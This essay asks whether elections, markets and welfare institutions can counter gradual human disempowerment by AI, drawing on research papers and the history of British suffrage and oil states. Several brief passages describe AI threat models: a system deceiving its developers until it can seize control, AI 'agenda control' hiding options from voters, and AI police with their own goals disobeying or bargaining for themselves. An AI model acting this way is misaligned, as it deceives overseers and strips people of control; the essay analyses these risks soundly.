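# Do democratic politics and markets already deal with gradual disempowerment by AI?

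## The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment and the objection that institutions already handle it

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025), which argues that institutions have served people fairly well because they depended on people, and that AI could end that dependence. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

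Skeptics answer that democracies and markets already deal with such shifts. They argue that labor policy, competition law, elections and consumer choice all respond when people's influence changes, so no new body has to manage them.

The worry about gradual disempowerment is that decisions that each make sense for the person making them could together disempower people, without anyone attacking anyone. Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI concerns other dangers, such as people using AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or an AI system with its own aims deceiving its developers until it can seize control. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, an autumn 2026 article for a general audience, illustrates gradual disempowerment with a hammer maker. A rival buys robots that work through the night and cost less than paying workers. Customers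 want the cheapest hammer and don't care who made it. The owner has known the workers' families for years but dismisses the workers anyway, because otherwise the company would go out of business.

### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that large systems such as governments and markets mostly produce what people want, but that nothing guarantees this. They call this "alignment", a word AI researchers use for how well an AI system's behavior fits what people want from it. A misaligned institution produces outcomes people do not want.

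The second claim is that people keep institutions aligned in two ways. One is explicit control, which is deliberate influence such as voting or boycotting a product. The other is implicit alignment. Institutions need people's work, taxes, cooperation or attention, so they tend to serve people even when no one is trying to influence them.

The paper's example from the economy is coffee. People want coffee and pay for it, so growers, shippers, roasters and cafés supply it without any authority ordering them to. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, the value of what the economy produces in a year, so much of production follows what households choose to buy. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital, is about 60%. Households can steer production with their purchases largely because producers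 pay them wages, and producers pay those wages because they need the labor. States similarly need citizens, Kulveit told CBS News, because citizens pay taxes and fight in the military.

Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit part escapes notice because it has never been absent. States have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide, but even these states relied on human beings. That reliance left people some influence and, they say, eventually brought down states that failed to meet basic needs. The last claim is a little too strong, since the North Korean government outlasted the famine of the 1990s. A state's need for people limits how badly it can treat them, but history suggests that it can still treat them very badly.

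The argument depends mostly on the third claim, that explicit control and implicit alignment both weaken as institutions rely less on human work and judgment. For implicit alignment, this follows almost by definition. For explicit control, it needs a reason, since people who lose their jobs keep their votes. The paper gives several reasons. People need income to buy things, and most people's income comes from wages. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep representing its citizens, an inference based on states that depend on oil revenue. Politicians might keep the formal power to legislate while AI systems advise them on what to pass, draft the laws and interpret them afterwards. AI could also give states more influence over culture and behavior than they have ever had, which would make it harder for people to organize.

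In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, describes a related way to undermine a vote, which he calls agenda control. An AI system does not vote but shapes which options the human voters see, and they never learn about the ones it left out.

The fourth claim is that where an institution already benefits from harming people, AI may act on that incentive more effectively than human staff did. For instance, a platform that earns money from compulsive scrolling could use AI to produce more compelling material at lower cost.

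The fifth claim addresses whether people would notice all this and use one institution to repair another, for example by protecting human jobs by law. The companies that gain from replacing workers can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on influencing public opinion, which brings them friendlier rules and then more wealth. In this way the economy, the state and culture can drift together, each making the others harder to correct. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because people harmed by a change also organize against it. The paper does not estimate how the two forces compare.

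Kulveit and colleagues conclude from these premises, in their sixth claim, that if the systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive. They call this an existential catastrophe because they expect it to be global and permanent. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, since an AI system that faithfully serves a company still helps that company replace its staff.

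### Relative and absolute disempowerment

"Disempowerment" can refer to two quite different futures. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control less and less of what happens. Their coffee may be better and cheaper than before, while a growing share of the economy goes to making things that no person asked for. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure their basic needs. Human life takes large amounts of land, energy and other resources, and people with nothing to sell could be outbid for them.

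*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could end human control of the future, classes the relative kind as permanent disempowerment. On its definition, people may remain numerous and prosperous, but they have lost the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, along with every realistic means of regaining it. The condition that the loss is irreversible matters because a loss people can still reverse is a familiar political problem, and skeptics argue that liberal institutions are good at reversing such losses.

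A third outcome is power concentration, in which most people are disempowered but a few keep control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers this more likely than the disempowerment of all humans. He grants that people will stop earning wages, but argues that the income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main states and AI companies would lose out if AI systems reliably told them the truth, since these leaders are few and would have every reason to coordinate. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans after researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

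Davidson's criticism of the hypothesis therefore gives little support to the view that institutions will cope, because people who have lost both their wages and their political influence are little better off if a few hundred others have kept theirs.

### Nobody owns prosperity either

The objection compares gradual disempowerment to the problem of keeping a country prosperous. No single agency or official is responsible for prosperity, yet rich countries exist and mostly stay rich, because failures hurt people who can do something about them. Voters remove governments that preside over slumps, courts enforce contracts and award damages, unions strike for a larger share, and buyers leave companies that treat them badly. On this view, if AI begins to erode people's influence, voters, courts, unions and buyers will respond in the same way, and their separate corrections will probably work better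 than a new authority whose designers would have to guess the problem in advance.

To "own" a problem can mean being answerable for it, as a central bank is answerable for inflation. It can also mean, more loosely, that scattered processes would correct the problem although nobody has assigned it to anyone. Skeptics claim only the second. Proponents therefore gain little by pointing out that no ministry has gradual disempowerment in its remit, nor do skeptics by listing the ministries and courts that deal with jobs, monopolies and elections. Whether the skeptics are right depends on whether the feedback channels, the routes by which people's wishes or needs change what institutions do, keep working when institutions no longer need people.

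In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib give the fullest argument that democratic politics and markets would deal with gradual disempowerment. They claim that markets under democratic government remain the best institutions even for a far future full of advanced AI. They compare present-day pessimists with Marx, who they think saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but failed to foresee the responses to them. On their account, voters don't need to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell when things are going badly and vote the incumbents out.

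According to this argument, if AI displaces most workers, most of the electorate will demand redistribution because they do not want to starve, and a party that ignores them will lose. The government will tax the income from AI and pay it out, the recipients will spend it, and producers will decide what to make based on that spending. In the coffee example, people would still order the coffee, although machines would grow, ship and pour it. Goldstein and Salib argue that even if one private company owned all AI labor, a leader who needs a majority to stay in power would find it politically easy to expropriate the company, or to regulate it heavily, and share out the proceeds.

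If this is right, the vote gives people power that does not depend on their work, and the third claim of the 2025 paper fails at its most important point. But this assumes that the government keeps holding elections and obeying the results. Goldstein and Salib note that taking the vote away requires either broad consent or a coup. This requirement offers some protection today, because a coup needs soldiers and police officers who will carry it out, but it would offer less if machines did their work.

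Goldstein and Salib also doubt the premise that human labor will lose its value. Even if AI is better than people at everything, hiring people may still be profitable, because an AI system that does one job is not available for another. An employer would pay a person up to what it costs to take an AI system away from its next-best use, so human wages could rise as AI becomes more productive. Economists call this comparative advantage. Goldstein and Salib note that the result holds only if there is plenty of valuable work left to do and communication between people and AI does not become too costly. Most importantly, the result reverses if AI labor and human life compete for the same scarce inputs. They concede that labor could become economically irrelevant, and they ask for a closer analysis of when that would happen.

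They write that liberal institutions will need updating, "perhaps radically", and give the example of letting AI systems vote, which would allow whoever could afford the most computers to create a majority. Skeptics can therefore support a good deal of new law while denying that a new kind of institution needs to take charge.

Davidson adds that a coup or an AI takeover may leave no chance to respond, whereas a gradual process becomes easier to understand as it unfolds, and people could use powerful AI to help them deal with it. In a reply below his post, Kulveit objected that the usual remedies, index funds for everyone and taxes on AI, work only if the state enforces them, which makes the state "more load-bearing" than before. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state, but he accepted the point for people who would depend on taxation for their income. *Position: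 Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI and argues that legislatures should pass such taxes early, before governments lose the incentive to do so. Waiting would let people learn more about the problem, but they may lose the means to act on it in the meantime, and neither side has shown which happens faster.

### What present cases can test

The hypothesis describes a possible future. Nobody has measured gradual disempowerment as an outcome, and there is no agreed way to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence as a number between 0, for no meaningful agency, and 1, for strong influence. It leaves open how to assess this influence, how it is distributed among people, and which decisions they can still contest. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological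 progress. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues does depend on AI that outperforms people in nearly every role.

The closest we have to direct evidence is about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with chatbots for signs that users were giving up their own judgment. It extends this to society at large by arguing that teams of people and AI might outcompete people who work alone, and that if the AI distorts what such teams produce, more and more important work would drift from human values. This is a reasonable conjecture about a later stage, but the conversations cannot confirm it.

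However, existing institutions have a record of responding when groups of people lost influence or stood to lose it. In nearly all of these cases, employers and governments still needed most people, so a success does not prove that the same response would work without that need. A case can still show what its success depended on, and four questions help identify this.

1. Did people notice the shift? Error correction by voters requires that they can tell something has gone wrong. A closed factory is hard to overlook. Boudreaux, in the interview with Homeland Security News Wire, expects the loss of human agency to feel like a convenience or a relief, and he would watch for slow trends, such as how often people override an AI recommendation and how much time they have to decide.
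2. Did anyone have a reason to act? Those who lose from a change usually do. The hammer maker had reasons too, and competition punished acting on them.
3. What leverage did they have, that is, what could they withhold or inflict that made others take account of them? This question bears most directly on the future, because some kinds of leverage disappear along with the work. A strike means nothing to an employer who needs no workers, while a vote, a lawsuit or a block of shares might keep its force for longer.
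4. Did the response preserve people's influence, or only compensate them for losing it? A severance payment and a right to refuse the new machine may cost the employer the same, but only the right leaves the worker a say in what happens next. Compensation, if it is generous and lasts, could prevent absolute disempowerment altogether. It would do nothing about the relative kind, in which people are comfortable and no longer decide.

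## How industrial Europe extended the vote and built the welfare state

The industrial revolution is the skeptics' best precedent. Machines changed what labor was worth and made their owners rich, while most workers could not vote. A century later, workers in the same countries had the vote, much higher wages and state pensions. Goldstein and Salib base much of their argument on this history.

They draw a comparison with Marx, who saw real dangers in downward pressure on wages, growing capital and growing concentrations of power. He projected these trends forward and predicted a crisis. Instead, wages rose far above their level in his time, inequality fell and political power spread. They write that Marx was wrong because he "could not solve for the equilibrium", meaning that he followed the trends without working out how people would respond to them. Firms found new uses for labor, and voters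 built the welfare state. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted the details, such as ultrasound technicians taking the place of coal miners.

Goldstein and Salib are right that failing to imagine a remedy is weak evidence that none will come. But even if nobody foresaw the responses to industrialization, those responses had causes. The precedent supports the skeptics only if similar causes would operate when AI does most of the work.

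### Wages, votes and pensions in Britain

The economic historian Robert Allen found in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker in Britain rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who in 1845 described the misery of English workers. From about the middle of the century, wages grew along with output. Marx and Engels described the decades before that fairly well, but they published their forecast just before the trend changed.

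Later work suggests that the pause was smaller. Nicholas Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), agreed that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their wages. But he found that the labor share changed little, and he attributed slow wage growth largely to slow technical progress. If Crafts is right, the precedent is less useful to both sides, because Britain's labor share did not collapse and its later prosperity can't show that a country would recover from such a collapse.

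Parliament extended the vote slowly. *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) puts the share of adult men who could vote in parliamentary elections at 11.8% before 1832. The Reform Act of that year raised it to 17.4%, the Act of 1867 to 33% and the Act of 1884 to around 55%. Since women could not vote in parliamentary elections, nearly three-quarters of all adults still had no vote after 1884. Parliament gave the vote to the remaining men and many women in 1918, and to the other women in 1928.

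Parliament legislated for social insurance later still, with state pensions in 1908 and health and unemployment insurance in 1911. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) report in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, and that the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% by 1900.

Three-quarters of a century passed between the first Reform Act and the first state pension. Goldstein and Salib write that the early industrializing nations were liberal, and Britain did have markets, courts and a parliament, but the great majority of British workers could not vote for most of Marx's life. The skeptics credit democracy with helping to correct industrial capitalism, yet Britain had little of it when the correction began. They therefore need to explain why the people who had the vote extended it to everyone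 else.

### Why a frightened elite would give away the vote

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite extended the vote because they feared revolution and nothing less would calm the poor. Earl Grey, the prime minister whose government introduced the first Reform Bill, told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". He had reason to worry, because laborers had rioted across the English countryside the year before in the Swing Riots.

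In the model, the elite could not keep the poor calm simply by paying them, because the poor would not have believed that the payments would continue. A small example with invented numbers shows how this works.

Suppose a country has ten people. Two are rich and earn 80 a year each, and eight are poor and earn 10 each. The rich hold all political power and can tax everyone at up to 50%. At higher rates, people would move their work out of the tax collector's reach. The government divides the revenue equally, so a 50% tax gives each person 12. A revolution would destroy half the economy and leave the poor to share the rest.

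| Yearly income | Each poor person | Each rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Rule by the rich, no transfer | 10 | 80 |
| Highest tax, shared equally | 17 | 52 |
| After a revolution | 15 | 0 |

In most years the poor are too disorganized to revolt. Each year there is a one-in-ten chance that an event such as a slump or a lost war makes a revolution possible.

1. In a calm year, the rich have no reason to share, so the poor get 10.
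2. In a dangerous year, the poor could revolt and get 15 every year from then on. The rich offer them the highest transfer, which would give them 17.
3. The poor know that next year will probably be calm and that the rich will then stop paying. If they value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, the offer is worth only as much to them as a steady 11.3 a year. They would rather revolt.
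4. The rich offer the vote instead. Since eight of the ten voters are poor, the majority will choose the highest tax in calm years too. A steady 17 is better than 15, so the poor accept. The rich keep 52, which is much less than 80 but better than nothing.

The vote works as a commitment because it turns a one-year threat into a claim that lasts indefinitely. In this example, the poor would revolt even if they expected to get the vote at the next dangerous moment, because waiting for it would be worth only about 14 a year. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction to their paper, but the example depends only on the arithmetic above.

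Goldstein and Salib use a later version of this model as one of their main arguments for democracy. They argue that elections let the rich credibly promise redistribution, which makes revolution less likely and leaves both sides better off than fighting would.

The model implies, oddly, that a strong workers' movement can help the rich avoid sharing power. If revolution were possible in seven years out of ten, the poor could expect the rich to pay most of the time. The promise would then be worth a little over 15 a year, and the rich could keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, got social insurance before democracy. Otto von Bismarck's government introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and old-age pensions in 1889. German men could vote for the national parliament, but it could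 not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled the vote in the countryside. Germany became a parliamentary democracy only in 1919, after military defeat and mutiny.

The skeptics Goldstein and Salib credit democratic government with producing the modern welfare state, but Germany created the first national system of social insurance under a government that voters could not remove. Bismarck was responding to organized workers, whose strength came partly from the need for their labor.

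### What happens when repression is cheap

In the example so far, the rich can only pay, share power or lose everything. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) adds repression. In its model, the rich can always defeat a revolt at some cost, and they extend the vote only if repression would cost them more than democracy would.

Democracy costs each rich person in the example 28 a year, forever. At the same discount as before, that is equivalent to losing 280 today. Suppose putting down a revolt costs each of them the equivalent of 400, counting the damage, the soldiers' pay and the danger that the soldiers will change sides. Extending the vote is then cheaper for them.

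Now suppose that automated surveillance and policing reduce the cost of repression to 20. The rich pay 20 in a dangerous year and keep their full 80 in all the others. They no longer have a reason to extend the vote, or even to offer the temporary transfer, which would cost them 28. This is true although the poor are as numerous and as angry as before.

Put simply, the proponents argue that the people who carried out repression often had relatives in the crowd, and machines would not.

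Goldstein and Salib accept that elites would have no special incentive to share if the risk of revolution fell to zero, but they doubt that it will fall that far. New technology might give ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons, which would give leaders more reason to fear them. An AI police force might also disobey, because AI systems could have goals of their own. If those systems were poor, they might demand redistribution themselves.

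Neither reply is very comforting. If ordinary citizens could threaten a state with cheap weapons of mass destruction, they could also kill one another, and the state would have a strong excuse for more surveillance. AI systems that bargained with leaders would be bargaining for themselves, and might get a larger share without people getting anything.

### Did the threat of revolution matter?

It is hard to test whether elites extended the vote out of fear, because when a concession works there is no revolution to observe. Aidt and Jensen measured the threat indirectly, using revolutions in other European countries. When one broke out, rulers and their opponents elsewhere learned that it could happen in their own countries. In March 1848, the Danish king heard about the fighting in Vienna and Berlin and offered a liberal constitution to the crowd outside his palace before anyone had attacked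 it.

Aidt and Jensen examined European countries between 1820 and 1938. One additional revolutionary event was associated with an increase of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighboring countries. It was also associated with 75% higher odds of a major suffrage reform. (Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. If the chance of reform in some year was 10%, then 75% higher odds would make it about 16%.)

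The main result could be a coincidence if countries that were about to democratize anyway also happened to be close to revolutions. Aidt and Jensen controlled for income, education, urbanization, inequality, war and other factors. They calculate that selection on unobserved factors would need to be 2.5 to 5.9 times as strong as selection on observed factors to explain the result away. This makes a coincidence unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

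In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues compare English constituencies near the Swing Riots with those farther away. They estimate that without the riots, the reform-friendly parties would not have won their House of Commons majority in 1831. They also find that riots caused by drought in Africa between 1990 and 2007 made democratic change more likely. They quote the economist Roger Congleton, who objects that governments adopted nearly all of the European reforms through existing constitutional procedures, often without a large revolt beforehand, and that many large demonstrations had no obvious effect.

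A threat can work without anyone carrying it out, so Congleton's objection does not refute the theory. But it leaves open the possibility that elites had other reasons to share power. If they had good reasons that did not depend on fear, workers' loss of leverage to AI would be less dangerous.

### An elite that wants more voters

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue that many members of the elite had a reason to extend the vote, because a small electorate is easy to bribe and they lose from the bribery.

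Their simplest example has two parties and an elite, half of the population, that can vote. Say there are 100 citizens with one coin each, and 50 of them can vote. A party can promise to spend all the coins on a public good, such as clean water, which is worth 3 coins to every citizen. Or it can promise to take all the coins and give 33 voters slightly more than 3 each. Those 33 are a majority of the 50, so the party that promises handouts wins. Nobody gets clean water, and the other 17 voters lose their coin and get nothing back.

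If all 100 citizens can vote, the party can still buy only 33 votes, which is no longer enough to win. Both parties therefore promise clean water, which gives everyone a benefit worth 3. The 33 members of the elite who used to get handouts are no worse off than before, and the other 17 are much better off. If members of the elite don't know in advance who will get the handouts, all of them should prefer to extend the vote, even without any threat from the poor.

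British spending fits this account in some ways. Lizzeri and Persico report that local governments' share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went to sewers, filtered water and paved roads. Cities badly needed these, since life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years in the 1830s and the cholera epidemic of 1831–32 killed 32,000 people in England. Meanwhile, spending on poor relief fell from about 2% of national output in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. This does not fit well with the simple explanation that the poor got the vote and immediately used it to tax the rich, although the 1832 Act mainly enfranchised the middle class, who had little reason to tax the rich.

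Basu and colleagues instead conclude that better public services were a result of the wider vote, not the reason for it. Elites agreed to reform when they had less to lose by extending the vote than by refusing to. The researchers used 300 parliamentary votes between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what share of men each member of parliament wanted to enfranchise. Liberals, who could expect new voters to support them, wanted a far larger electorate than Conservatives did. In both parties, members from the most unequal constituencies favored an electorate 10 to 20 percentage points smaller than members from the most equal ones did.

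Their result on inequality is that elites are less willing to share power when they stand to lose more from redistribution, unless refusing would also hurt them more. Elites would therefore have more reason to refuse if AI made incomes much more unequal.

Lizzeri and Persico say their explanation can coexist with a threat of revolution, and I see no reason historians must choose one. Their account helps the skeptics because it doesn't require a threat from people without votes. But the British elite still depended on other people. They lived in the same cities as the poor, so they caught the same diseases, and industrialists wanted workers who could read. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* describes a wider family of theories in which elites extend the vote when they can't pay for a valuable public project by themselves. An elite with its own AI workforce might be able to pay for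 everything it wanted and live far enough from everyone else to avoid their diseases.

The enfranchisement of women is better evidence for the skeptics. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing social values probably explain it, since the suffragettes did not pose a serious threat of revolution. They add that women's suffrage had few consequences for redistribution between rich and poor, so elites had less to lose. People's moral views can therefore lead them to extend power to a group that could not have seized it, at least when elites lose little by doing so.

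### Mass armies and schools

Some of the taxes that paid for the welfare state had more to do with war than with voting. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage used data from 1816 to 2000 to study why countries began to tax large inheritances heavily. They found very strong evidence that mass mobilization for war was a cause, but little evidence that extending the vote was.

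Their book *Taxing the Rich* (2016) attributes this to people's sense of fairness. When a government conscripts millions of ordinary men while factory owners profit from war contracts, people find it hard to defend low taxes on the rich. Higher taxes seem a fair match for the risk that soldiers take with their lives. Basu and colleagues likewise found that many reluctant Conservatives seem to have accepted the vote for all men because of the First World War.

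I think this finding favors the proponents more than any other from the period. People could vote both before and during the wars. The change was that the state needed them as soldiers and could no longer pretend that the burdens were equal. A state that fights with drones and autonomous weapons would not have to ask its citizens to serve, so they could not claim to be owed anything in return.

A government can respond to unrest by expanding schooling, without giving people more influence. Acemoglu and Robinson list mass education among the benefits that followed the vote. But in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), which Kulveit and colleagues cite, Agustina Paglayan found that states in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the central government built up schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan argues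 that it did so to teach obedience and respect for authority, and that this helps explain why so many school systems began under undemocratic governments. Children still learned to read, and some presumably read things their government disliked. But we can learn little about who was in control from the number of school places or the amount of welfare payments.

### Does the vote still need the leverage that won it?

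Skeptics can accept that workers won the vote by frightening those in power and still deny that this matters now. Citizens of democracies already have the vote, so they only need to keep it.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model can't show whether people would keep the vote, because it assumes that nobody can take it away. They defend this assumption by saying that people are relatively hard to exclude once they have the vote and have formed parties. Their own account of France contains a counterexample. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848. In 1850, new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men, and in 1851 Louis Napoleon ended the republic in a coup.

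In the numerical example, each rich person would gain 28 a year by abolishing elections, so the vote is safe only while a coup would cost them more than that gain is worth. Automated forces would probably lower the cost of both coups and repression.

Workers have sometimes protected democracy directly by refusing to work. In March 1920, soldiers seized Berlin and tried to replace the new German republic with a nationalist government. Unions called a general strike, civil servants refused to carry out orders, and the coup collapsed within days. AI systems staffing a government would not refuse such orders unless someone had designed them to.

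However, being needed for their labor does not guarantee people the vote. After the American Civil War, Black men in the Southern states gained the vote under the protection of federal troops. When the troops withdrew, white Southerners used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to take it back from nearly all of them by the early twentieth century, even though landowners depended on Black workers throughout.

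Top income tax rates also give some evidence of how long a gain can outlast the conditions that produced it. Governments in Britain and the United States raised these rates sharply in the world wars and kept them at around 70% or higher for roughly three decades after 1945. By 1988 they had cut them to 40% in Britain and 28% in the United States. Goldstein and Salib describe taxes on the highest earners in liberal societies as durably high, which is true compared with 1900. But both countries abandoned their highest rates within about two generations of the mass armies, even though there had been no coup and everyone could still vote.

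I think the vote can survive long calm periods without a constant threat of revolution, and during those periods it lets people defend interests they could not defend by force. But something must make elections hard to abolish or ignore. In industrial Europe, that was mostly the need for cooperation from soldiers, officials and workers. The precedent skeptics cite shows that people can turn temporary leverage into lasting rights. That gives people who expect AI to weaken their leverage a reason to secure such rights while soldiers and officials are still human.

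## States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes

Industrial Europe's rulers needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and people used that need to win rights. A government that gets most of its money from oil needs its citizens much less. Oil states show how such a government behaves, so they are the best precedent for those who argue that AI could gradually disempower people.

Political scientists call such a country a rentier state. A rent, in this sense, is income from controlling something scarce. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the owner earns $60 in rent and needs very few workers to do so.

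### How oil money replaces bargaining

Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory in *The Rentier State* (1987), a book about Arab countries. Beblawi defines a rentier state as one where foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help to produce it. Everyone else spends the money or helps to hand it out.

The theory builds on the history of taxation in early modern England and France, where many historians think people demanded representation because their kings tried to tax them. An example with invented numbers shows why a king might agree.

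Suppose a ruler needs 100 coins a year. If he collects them by force, the inspectors and soldiers cost him 40, so he has to take 140 from people who hide what they can. If he lets the taxpayers' representatives approve his spending, people pay more willingly and collection costs only 10. He gives up some control and saves 30. Now suppose someone finds oil that brings him 100 a year. He no longer needs the taxes, so his subjects and their representatives can't influence him by offering or refusing to pay them.

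Oil money also lets a ruler buy loyalty with jobs and subsidies, and pay for police and soldiers in case that fails. If businesses and associations all depend on government money, few people can organize against the government without risking their livelihoods.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) collects cases that fit this account. In Kuwait and Qatar, rulers became less accountable to merchants once they had oil. In Jordan, people pressed harder for representation when foreign aid and money sent home by Jordanians abroad fell in the 1980s. But Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but did not produce parliaments. The link between taxation and representation may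 fit English history better than the history of the rest of the world.

### From oil to AI

This theory is the basis for Kulveit and colleagues' warning about states that live on taxes from AI. They add that redistribution would keep people fed but would also make them dependent on a state over which they had lost their economic leverage.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, told Rob Wiblin in 2025 that citizens who live on a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would also become rivals, because if the total is fixed, any group that wins more money takes it from the others. He conceded that people could instead campaign together for a larger total. He also expects governments to restrict protest, because a state can tolerate road blockades when most people have to be at work, but might not survive them if a third of the population had nothing else to do.

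In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) named the problem after the "resource curse", the idea that countries with valuable natural resources end up worse governed and poorer. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect AI to remove the financial reason for looking after ordinary people. For example, governments fund schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and that return would disappear even if parents always prefer human teachers.

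*The Intelligence Curse* gives two reasons why AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so oil states have some reason to develop other industries and the people who would work in them. Oil states also still need people to run the oil fields, the ministries and the army.

Drago and Laine also suggest that the curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets start to look like those of Norway, where oil provides about 30% of state revenue, and Saudi Arabia, where it provides 75%. For comparison, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. However, Norway is among the best-governed countries in the world, so a budget like Norway's is weak evidence of the curse on its own.

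Most oil states own the oil and sell it, whereas private companies own the leading AI systems, so governments would have to get AI revenue by taxing those companies. A government that gets most of its revenue from five companies has to bargain with them, much as the king in the example had to bargain with his taxpayers. Taxation might therefore still lead to political representation, but for the companies rather than for citizens.

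Even among dictatorships, oil has had very different effects on how people live. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, each had a single ruler for decades, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept the oil money.

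Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences largely to rulers' fear of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion early in his reign and responded by providing public services, as some European elites had done when threatened with revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a regime can take back what it gave once the danger passes, and that AI surveillance would let it spot most rebellions early. Far fewer Omani children died, but Omanis still could not vote the sultan out.

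### Does oil keep countries undemocratic?

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and found that greater dependence on oil exports predicted a lower score five years later, controlling for the country's earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population and OECD membership. A country that depended on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings governments little rent.

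Oil did the most harm to democracy in poor countries. Ross calculated the effect of a discovery that produced $10 billion of oil a year in a country of 20 million people. The country's democracy score would fall by 0.93 points within five years if its income was $800 per person, but by only 0.16 if its income was $8,000. He noted that large discoveries seemed to have done no harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

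His test of the tax mechanism gave a weaker result. Governments that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. The association faded after two or three years. The measure also combines taxes on people with taxes on companies, so the result doesn't show whether a government funded by taxes on AI companies would behave like one funded by taxes on its citizens.

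A more basic problem with comparing countries is that those with oil may also tend to have histories that make democracy unlikely, in which case the effect of those histories would look like an effect of oil. Saudi Arabia has a great deal of oil and does not elect its ruler, but it was already an absolute monarchy when geologists found the oil. Ross's article contains a hint of this problem in a footnote, where he reports that oil had no statistically significant effect when he used a method that removes the lasting differences between countries.

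Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) centers on this objection. They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic as its oil income rises. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals and found this pattern in only eight. In 19 countries, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded there was no resource curse.

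Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. They pointed out that Haber and Menaldo had compared oil countries only with their own pasts. Democracy spread widely after the mid-1970s, so an oil country could become somewhat more democratic and still fall behind similar countries without oil. Such a gain is therefore not evidence that oil is harmless to democracy.

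They also argued that governments received little of the oil money before the 1970s. A handful of foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalized the industry. By one estimate, their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil weakens democracy by making rulers rich, it could not have had much effect while the money went to foreign shareholders.

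The data fit this explanation. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with at least $100 of oil income per person became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other dictatorships. After 1980, the other dictatorships became democracies more than twice as often, or about five times as often if the threshold is raised to $500. Andersen and Ross also found the effect when they controlled for lasting differences between countries.

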